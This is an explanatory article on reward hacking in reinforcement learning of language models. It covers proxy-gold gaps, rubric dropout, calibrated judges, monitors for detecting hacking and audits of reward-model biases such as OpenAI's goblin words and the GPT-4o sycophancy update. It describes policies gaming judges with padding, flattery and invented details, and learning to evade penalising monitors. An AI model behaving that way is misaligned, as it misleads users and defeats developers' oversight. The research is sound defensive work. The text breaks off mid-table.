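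In the medical run, the gold judge's score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, with science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The training judge's mistakes almost all favoured the policy. Measured against the gold judge's verdicts at step 600 of the medical run, it wrongly accepted 41.5% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%.

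Many of the training criteria, such as "well-organized", were general and recurred across prompts. Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy such a criterion, it earns points on every prompt at every step. Yang's team tried to prevent this with rubric dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion now earns points only some of the time, whereas a good answer does well on almost any selection.

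With half the criteria removed, the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 rose by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The score still declined during training, however, and in science it fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 31.2%, higher than the dropout run's late-training average of 30.1%. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Removing 60% of the criteria was too much in medicine, where the score was slightly lower than with no dropout.

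The team ran most settings only once. They report that removing half the criteria raised the score of the medical policy with 4 billion parameters from 23.2% to 26.2%. But they mention in the appendix that a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, no better than the ordinary run. The medical gains could therefore be partly chance, and the larger gains in science are better evidence.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If two criteria both reward numbered lists and each is independently removed half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together. For the largest policy, this raised the gold score late in training by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

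### A judge that stayed close to the truth

In a November 2026 experiment, the gap between reward and correctness did not widen during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to solve mathematics problems. A judge model with about 27 billion parameters estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, without access to the answer key. The researchers ran each question through the judge with the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and then calibrated the probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models.

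An answer key made it possible to check all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap showed no upward trend. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on a random reward raised it only to 72.8%.

The experiment doesn't show that calibration kept the gap stable. A comparison judge built on the same language model, with about twice the calibration error, also underestimated accuracy throughout, by 0.09 to 0.13. The policy trained with it reached 75.5%, but each policy was trained only once, so the difference between them could be chance. The calibrated judge became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it usually failed. The judge's average reward there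 was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved a little over 50 steps, and the judge did not accept a growing share of wrong answers.

The two projects differ in several other ways that could explain their results:

| | Rubric runs | Calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether an answer meets about 30 criteria, many of them about form | Whether the final answer is correct |
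| What counts as the truth | A stronger AI judge | An answer key |
| Where the gap was measured | New prompts with new rubrics | The training problems |
| Size of the policy | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Length of training | 600 steps | 100 steps |

The length of training may matter most. The medical run's gold score did not fall until about step 240, so it too would have shown no problem at step 100, although steps in the two projects are not the same size. The kind of question probably matters as well. A policy can satisfy a criterion about organisation by adding headers, but it has fewer ways to make a wrong number look right to a much larger model. Testing whether calibration helps would require training for several hundred steps on open-ended tasks, with the same judge before and after calibration.

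### From a gold model to people

Summaries and most other writing have no answer key, so a gold model has to stand in for human judges, and it makes errors of its own. Gao's gold model was one of the InstructGPT reward models, which often ranked responses differently from their own labellers. Raychev's gold judge matched 79% of the preferences implied by Reddit votes, but the team measured this on stories written by people, not on the stories their policies later produced.

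A judge's instructions can also affect which model it prefers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. A stronger judge wrongly accepted fewer criteria, but it couldn't correct for faults the rubric didn't cover. A gold judge that grades with the training rubric can miss the same faults.

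The 2020 experiments with people support the general shape of Gao's curves, but a gold model can't show where the peak lies for human readers. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's errors, its score will keep rising while the policy exploits them, and will peak later than it would for human readers. Gao and colleagues mention such shared errors as one reason their results may not carry over to real use. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

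The newspaper can still use a gold judge to choose which versions of its policy to show people. It could save the policy every 20 steps, find the version with the highest gold score, and ask readers to compare its summaries with those from a version saved after half as many steps. If readers prefer the earlier version, the gold score peaked too late, and the newspaper should test even earlier versions.

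## Detecting the gap while training is under way

A curve measured on one training run doesn't show exactly when the next run will go wrong, so developers also need to check the policy while it trains. The most informative monitors compare the value model's scores with a trusted reference on the policy's current outputs, which requires human labels or calls to an expensive judge. Cheaper monitors use only the outputs and scores that training already produces, but most of them detect changes in the policy without showing whether it has become worse.

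### Comparing scores with a reference

The mean gap is the simplest comparison. At each checkpoint, developers score a sample of current outputs with the value model and with the reference, and average the differences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(\text{proxy}_i - \text{reference}_i\big),$$

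where $N_t$ is the number of outputs sampled at training step $t$.

To compare the reward model's scores with readers' choices, the newspaper can express both as win rates. At each checkpoint, it pairs new summaries with summaries that the starting model wrote for the same meetings. Suppose that at step 100 the reward model predicts readers will prefer the new summary 80% of the time, and they actually prefer it 70% of the time. At step 300, the prediction is 95%, but readers prefer the new summary only 68% of the time. The gap has grown from 10 points to 27. This growth matters more than the size of the gap at any one step, because an overconfident reward model can show a gap from the first step.

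In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked a rolling correlation and a regret gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They also recorded a true reward, not used in training, of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

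The rolling correlation is the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the latest 128 outputs. It stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.020. With 128 outputs, chance often produces values between −0.17 and 0.17, so the final value indicates no relationship between the two rewards. The correlation showed that the proxy was bad, but it did not identify a point at which training went wrong.

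Correlation can also miss a fault that affects every output equally. Suppose readers would rate five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the reward model's scores match those ratings. If the policy then adds an invented sum to all five, and the reward model gives each 3 points it doesn't deserve, the correlation is still 1 but the mean gap has risen from 0 to 3. Correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong, because a policy whose outputs have become very similar leaves little real variation for the scores to track.

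The regret gap compares how much each reward has risen since training began:

$$\text{RG}(t) = \big[\bar p(t) - \bar p(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar q(t) - \bar q(0)\big].$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are smoothed averages of the proxy and true rewards, and $\alpha$ is how much the proxy normally rises when the true reward rises by one point. Sahoo and Shenk estimated $\alpha$ from the first 10% of training by dividing the covariance of $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ by the variance of $\bar q$. If the newspaper's proxy rose 0.4 in that period while readers' ratings rose 0.2, $\alpha$ would be about 2. If the proxy has since risen 1.5 in total and the ratings 0.5, the regret gap is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.5.

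In the legal experiment, the regret gap ended at about 1.1. The proxy rose by about 2.2, so according to the formula, half of that rise was real improvement. But accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The policy had learned to write up to the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut off the answer at the end.

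One weakness of the formula is that its calibration relies on a short, noisy stretch of training, and a badly estimated $\alpha$ can make small random changes in the true reward look like progress. The calibration also assumes that training starts well, but in a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within the calibration period.

The reference, average true reward, was also a weakness. Before training, the policy was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell 43 points, but the reference barely moved because giving no answer earned as much as guessing. Counting the responses that contained an answer would have revealed the failure without any labels.

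As a warning sign, Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score for how lawyerly a response looked. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The score climbed to 0.98 out of 1 and could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained one model once, so another run may give different figures, but any monitor that measures the same features as the proxy could fail in this way.

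### How many labels a check needs

If readers are the reference, the newspaper can track how often the reward model agrees with them on pairs of current summaries. It compares a sample from early in training with a separate one from later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each sample needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

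comparisons.

| Fall in agreement | Comparisons in each sample |
|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | 330 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 |
| 75% to 73% | 7,500 |

A small newspaper can afford to detect a large failure, such as a fall in agreement from 75% to 65%, but not a slight one. If each labeller is right 84% of the time, that fall means the reward model's accuracy has dropped further, from about 87% to 72%. Taking the majority of three labels on each pair would make the fall easier to detect and reduce the sample needed to about 180 pairs. But it would take about 530 labels, so the newspaper should spend its money on single labels for more pairs.

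Agreement can also fall because the policy has improved. Late in training most summaries may be good, and two good summaries are hard for anyone to rank. The newspaper can check for this by having two readers rank some of the same pairs. If the readers disagree with each other more than before, the pairs have probably become harder. Pairing new summaries with old ones, as in the win-rate comparison, reduces the problem.

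### Checking many times in one run

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. If the newspaper runs 20 independent tests during training, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The newspaper could require stronger evidence by lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), but each test would then need about 620 comparisons instead of 330.

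Sequential tests handle repeated checks more cheaply by accumulating evidence across them. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s. Suppose the newspaper knows from a large early sample that agreement is 75%, and wants to detect a fall to 65%. It starts with the number 1 and updates it after every label:

- If the reader agrees with the reward model, it multiplies the number by 0.65/0.75, or 0.87.
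- If the reader disagrees, it multiplies the number by 0.35/0.25, or 1.4.

The number is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the labels are if agreement is 65% than if it is 75%. If agreement is still 75% or higher, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the editor checks it. If agreement is 65% from the start of the test, the number reaches 20 after about 130 labels on average.

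The test is designed to detect a fall of a particular size, so a decline to 73% would probably never trigger it. It also reacts slowly if the reward model works well at first. After 500 labels with 75% agreement, the number would typically be around 1/100,000, so the newspaper would need almost 600 more labels to detect a fall that began then.

A variant that E. S. Page published in 1954 solves the second problem by resetting the number to 1 whenever it drops below 1. Because the number can't stay below 1, false alarms will happen eventually, so the threshold has to be higher. At a threshold of 1,000, the test detects the fall after about 250 labels, and false alarms are tens of thousands of labels apart on average. If the newspaper collects 50 labels at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm in the whole run is about 2%.

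### Movement without direction

KL divergence needs no reference, because the training program already computes the probabilities it depends on, but it measures only how far the model has moved. In the legal experiment, the logged KL divergence was 0.007 at step 45, by which time accuracy on the smaller test had fallen 17 points. Training programs often log the average per token. If this one did, the divergence over a 200-token response was about 1.5 nats, which is still small for reinforcement learning.

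KL divergence is more useful for deciding when to collect labels. The newspaper could collect a batch each time the divergence rises by a set amount, so that it checks more often when the policy is changing quickly.

### Stress tests

An evaluator stress test examines what the value model responds to. Ibne Farabi Shihab, Sanjeda Akter and Anuj Sharma proposed one in 2026 that compares the effect of changing an output's formatting with the effect of changing its content.

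The newspaper could take 100 current summaries and make two altered copies of each, one with the same facts but no headings or bullet points, and one with the same layout that omits a decision or gets a sum of money wrong. The reward model scores all three versions. If removing the formatting lowers the score by 0.2 on average and damaging the content lowers it by 1.0, content affects the score five times as much as formatting. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.5 later in training, the policy has moved to outputs whose scores depend more on layout than on facts.

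An edit meant to change only the formatting may also change the quality of a summary. Turning a clear list into one long paragraph, for example, may make the summary worse to read, and the reward model would be right to mark it down, so somebody has to check a sample of the edited copies. The test also covers only the features its designers thought to change, so a test of headings would not detect invented sums. And a reward model may be sensitive to formatting that the policy never exploits, so the newspaper should follow the result over time rather than rely on a single measurement.

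Wang and colleagues note that Shihab's team worked on systems other than language models and on DPO training. It is therefore uncertain how well the method works when a policy trains against a rubric.

### Looking for unusual responses

Another approach is to look for responses unlike anything the starting model wrote. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model called InfoRM for this. Like other reward models, InfoRM turns each response into a list of numbers before calculating a score. Its training favours numbers that help predict people's choices and penalises it for keeping other information about the response. The aim is to discard irrelevant features such as length.

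The monitor measures how far a response's numbers $s$ lie from those of the starting model's responses, which have average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s-\mu).$$

This distance takes account of how much each number usually varies. Suppose InfoRM used only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 1 on the first and 0.3 on the second is one standard deviation away on the first and three on the second, so $D^2$ is 1 + 9, or 10. If the starting responses follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and 0.7% of starting responses would be at least this far away. Miao's team counts a response as an outlier if this percentage is below 1%, and tracks the share of outliers during training.

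The tests covered four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off topic, or wordy and repetitive, and those responses were much farther from the starting policy's responses than others were. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and later rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the starting one also declined late in those runs. The two signs support each other, but GPT-4, not people, supplied both the hacking labels and the preferences.

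Miao and colleagues recommend using the share of outliers as a signal for stopping training early. If 1% of ordinary responses are outliers, a sample of 500 should contain about five, and 12 or more would appear by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The true baseline may not be 1%, because the team removes extreme starting responses before estimating the normal range, which narrows it. The newspaper should measure the baseline on fresh responses from the starting model, and should set a higher threshold if it plans to test every checkpoint.

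The method depends on both InfoRM's representation and the formula used to measure distance within it. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were often harmless, and simpler measures of distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones even within InfoRM. The newspaper therefore can't apply the formula to its existing reward model, but it could train an InfoRM model purely as a monitor, since Miao's team used one to monitor policies trained against other reward models.

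An unusual response also isn't necessarily a bad one. A policy that learned to explain budgets far better than the starting model might produce many outliers. Counting outliers can also miss bad responses, because a policy that only repeats a bad habit of the starting model might produce few of them. A rise in outliers is a good reason to have people read them before deciding whether to stop training.

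### Adding a known bias to a judge

It is hard to test a monitor on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when they began to go wrong. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by causing the problem themselves. In their environment, called CHERRL, one AI judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge checks for a feature that the researchers have chosen to reward:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times b,$$

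where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on the proxy. The clean score serves as the reference, although it comes from an AI judge that may have biases of its own.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. On each task, they tested four judge biases: towards certain words or phrases, a well-wishing tone, self-praise, and a particular layout. The judge with the word bias favoured "empower" in the instruction task and closing lines such as "feel free to ask" in the health task.

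They defined the onset of reward hacking as the point when both the mean gap and the share of top-scoring responses that used the shortcut had reached their thresholds. Because the bonus is 0.5, a mean gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of all responses earned it. They smoothed both signals over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave 12 possible onsets for each run. They took the most frequent one as the onset and reported the range of all 12.

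Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

| Task | Added bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

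The tone bias in the instruction task and the layout bias in the health task did not lead to reward hacking. Wang's team suspects that the policy rarely wrote responses with that tone or layout, so it had little chance to learn that they earned higher reward.

The odds ratio offers a possible explanation for the timing. It measures whether the shortcut tends to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose the shortcut is a phrase used in 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for successful answers and 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for unsuccessful ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common among successful answers, so training that favours good answers also makes the shortcut more common. Training on the task discourages the shortcut when the ratio is below 1.

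Shortcuts with lower odds ratios generally took longer to appear (rank correlation −0.83 across the six runs). With so few runs, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The pattern also held with bonus sizes of 0.3 and 1.0, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer who already suspects a feature could calculate its odds ratio early in training to judge how soon it might spread.

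Shortcuts seemed to spread faster after onset when the policy could produce them more easily. In five runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The layout bias spread more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the original model succeeded only 66% of the time with the layout, compared with 95% to 100% for the others.

The shortcuts hurt performance. The original model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark, and training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. With the word bias it rose only to 44.4, and with the tone bias only to 43.2. A developer who compared the word-bias and tone-bias policies only with the original model would have seen progress.

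### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang's team then tested whether AI systems could find the onset without seeing the clean score or the bonus. Their own detector is an agent, a language model that uses tools to read the logs and run calculations on them. The logs contain the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores from each step. The agent typically compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

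The researchers compared it with general coding agents and with a fixed monitor. The fixed monitor read three responses and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately.

| Run | Onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
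| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps from the reference on average, and most of that error came from the layout run, where its answer was still within the range. A general coding agent built on the same language model was off by 33 steps on average, and agents built on three Claude models by 45 to 70. The fixed monitor missed three runs and raised the alarm 146 steps early in another. Giving the monitor the proxy scores did not help. A polite closing line looks harmless in any single response, and the problem is visible only when one compares many responses and finds that nearly all have acquired one.

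These results are encouraging for examining a finished run but are weaker evidence for catching a problem as it happens. The agent had the whole log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious, and a monitor running at step 100 would not have those responses for comparison. When the researchers limited the agent's tool calls, it often placed the shortcut's onset near the end of training because it noticed the shortcut only where it was most common.

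All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that always reports a problem would never miss one, so the two runs without hacking would have been a useful test. The biases were simple patterns added one at a time, whereas a real judge may have several that overlap.

The agent can find the right step but misidentify the cause. In the health run with self-praise, one version came within a step of the onset but described the shortcut as a formatting template, so the newspaper would still have to investigate which feature was responsible. Running the agent once cost the researchers about five cents, so the newspaper could afford to run it on the log so far at every checkpoint and use its findings to choose which summaries people should read.

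### When the monitor becomes part of training

Once a monitor works, developers may want to subtract a penalty from the reward when it raises a warning. Training then pushes the policy to avoid warnings, either by behaving better or by finding behaviour that the monitor misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a wider form of this problem, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and can develop shared blind spots.

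*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that policies learned to evade monitors used to penalise them, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would keep working during training. A fall in warnings is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the policy has been trained to reduce them. The same applies to the results from Miao's team, who also used their distance measure as a training penalty. The low share of outliers in those runs shows that the penalty worked, but only a separate check can show whether the responses were better.

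Keeping one monitor out of training helps, but it may not be enough. In experiments at Aether Research, reported in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against one monitor sometimes made another less accurate, even though the second played no part in the reward. The newspaper should therefore keep comparing its held-out monitor with fresh human labels, including on summaries that the monitor has classified as normal.

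## Finding the features a reward model wrongly favours

An alarm during training can show that the reward model's scores no longer match readers' judgements, but not which features of the summaries are raising scores undeservedly. To find out, the newspaper needs a candidate feature, such as exact sums of money, and a way to test whether the reward model favours it.

### Comparing outputs to the same task

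The simplest test uses summaries that the policy has already written. For each meeting, the editor picks one summary that contains an exact sum and one that doesn't, and counts how often the one with the sum scores higher. If sums had nothing to do with the score, this would happen about half the time. Suppose it happens in 132 of 200 meetings, or 66%. The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

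Both summaries must describe the same meeting. Sums of money appear mostly in summaries of budget meetings, so a reward model that scored those summaries higher for some other reason would seem to favour sums even if they had no effect on its scores.

Two summaries of one meeting can still differ in other ways, and the one that includes the sum may be more thorough. The editor can rule this out by changing only the suspected feature and scoring the summary again, as in a stress test. A program can delete a word, but changing a summary's tone takes a language model, which tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o, when asked to change a text's sentiment, nearly always corrected the typos as well.

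Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Suppose a language model rewrites a negative film review as a positive one, and the score rises from 1.0 to 2.5. The difference of 1.5 includes any reward for typos corrected in the rewrite. The language model then turns the rewrite back into a negative review, which scores 1.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the difference between them, 0.9, is a better estimate of the effect of sentiment. This works if the language model makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes add the same amount to the score whether the review is positive or negative. Corrected typos probably meet the first condition, but extra detail that appears only in the positive versions would not.

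Other reward models can serve as a further check. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model for a bias towards the word "AI" by having GPT-4.1-mini write two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. The reward model preferred the response with "AI" 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models more often preferred the response without it, so better writing probably doesn't explain the tested model's preference.

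### When a favoured feature deserves its score

A reward model that favours exact sums may be right, because readers may want them too. To find out, the editor has to show people the same pairs.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them too much). They used double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority choice of three people on each pair. They tested four reward models and three AI judges, measuring how often each chose the version with more of the feature (the skew) and how often its choice differed from the human majority's.

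The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time. People usually preferred the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

Comparing skews alone can also miss a fault. If a reward model and a group of readers each prefer the longer version in 60% of pairs, they could still disagree on up to 80% of the pairs. The reward models in the experiment favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but often disagreed with people about which ones to favour.

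AI judges would have been a poor substitute for people, because the AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

### OpenAI's creature words

Matched comparison helped OpenAI explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

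The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The instructions explained part of this, but the words had been increasing from one release to the next, so staff suspected that training was amplifying them. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

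That figure is a share of datasets, not of pairs, so it shows that the preference was widespread but not how large it was. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the other playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

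OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. Some of that data comes from earlier models, so a habit that one model acquires through reward can pass to the next through imitation. The search also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which is a reason to read the examples before deleting them.

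OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data that contained the words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to discourage them. Correcting a reward therefore may not be enough if later training data already contains examples of the habit.

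### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a more serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a training run without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

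Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so flattery could raise both the reward and the test results. The expert testers did not depend on those ratings, so their doubts were useful evidence even though nobody had quantified them.

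By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and could block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and list known limitations with each update.

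OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no launch test measured it. Staff could have tested for it in advance by comparing matched pairs of replies that gave the same advice with and without flattery. Nobody could have been expected to test for goblins. Users and staff had to notice the habit first, and even then a 175% increase seemed harmless until somebody traced it to a reward. A developer therefore needs regular tests for known features and some way of searching for new ones.

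### Regular tests and open searches

Tests for a known feature should check whether a reward model wrongly penalises it as well as whether it wrongly favours it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often. A test that checked only whether padding raised the score would not have detected the newer models' bias.

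To search for unknown features, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose candidates:

1. The language model reads responses with their scores and suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Other language models edit responses to add or remove each feature.
3. The program keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but that an AI judge dislikes.
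4. The language model suggests variations on those features, and the cycle repeats.

The search covered 20 topics and used a reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. It produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. The search started with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then moved to doubled words and extra spacing before finding this preference. The reward model also favoured invented details about events that had never happened. Adding these details raised the score by 2.5 on average, but the AI judge preferred the version that included them only 16% of the time.

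Some preferences appeared only with certain prompts. The same reward model strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The newspaper should therefore test prompts about budget meetings separately from those about planning disputes.

The search will miss any feature that the AI judge also overrates. Sycophancy could be one, given how the AI judges in Bharadwaj's experiment responded to flattery.

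A plausible explanation of a score also needs testing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why one response outscored another, and checked each explanation in two ways. Adding the named feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. Only 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both checks. From 50 pairs, the researchers identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for restating the user's details and for adding a confidence range to an estimate. This list needs human judgement too, because a confidence range can be either padding or useful information.

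Failing to find a superficial feature is weak evidence that none exists. *UNMASK* (2026), a tool that looks for superficial features separating good answers from bad ones, rediscovered length, formatting and apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them. In the part of the benchmark about precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. Either that part has no such feature, or the tool could not describe it.

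### Regression on labelled features

Features often occur together. Suppose that headings add 0.2 to a summary's score and extra length adds 1.0, and that 80% of summaries with headings are long, compared with 20% of those without. Summaries with headings then score higher by

$$0.2 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 1.0 = 0.8$$

on average, and most of that difference comes from length. Regression estimates the separate effects from ordinary outputs, without any editing. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used the formula

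$$r = \alpha + \sum_f \beta_f\,x_f + \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is a text's score, $\alpha$ is a baseline for its prompt, and $x_f$ is 1 if the text has feature $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_f$ estimates how much the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained.

The team applied this to 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for the two intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 other features, including eloquence and positive sentiment. The team compared two versions of an open reward model, fitted before and after its developers added the Anthropic data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the new data made the model favour harmless answers, but the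 model still rewarded eloquence.

The paper also reports "alignment resistance" of 26%, the share of all pairs in which the later model gave the higher score to the text that the human labeller had rejected. The later model's pairwise accuracy was therefore 74% on data it had trained on. The earlier model's accuracy was 57%.

| Ranking before the new data | Ranking after | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
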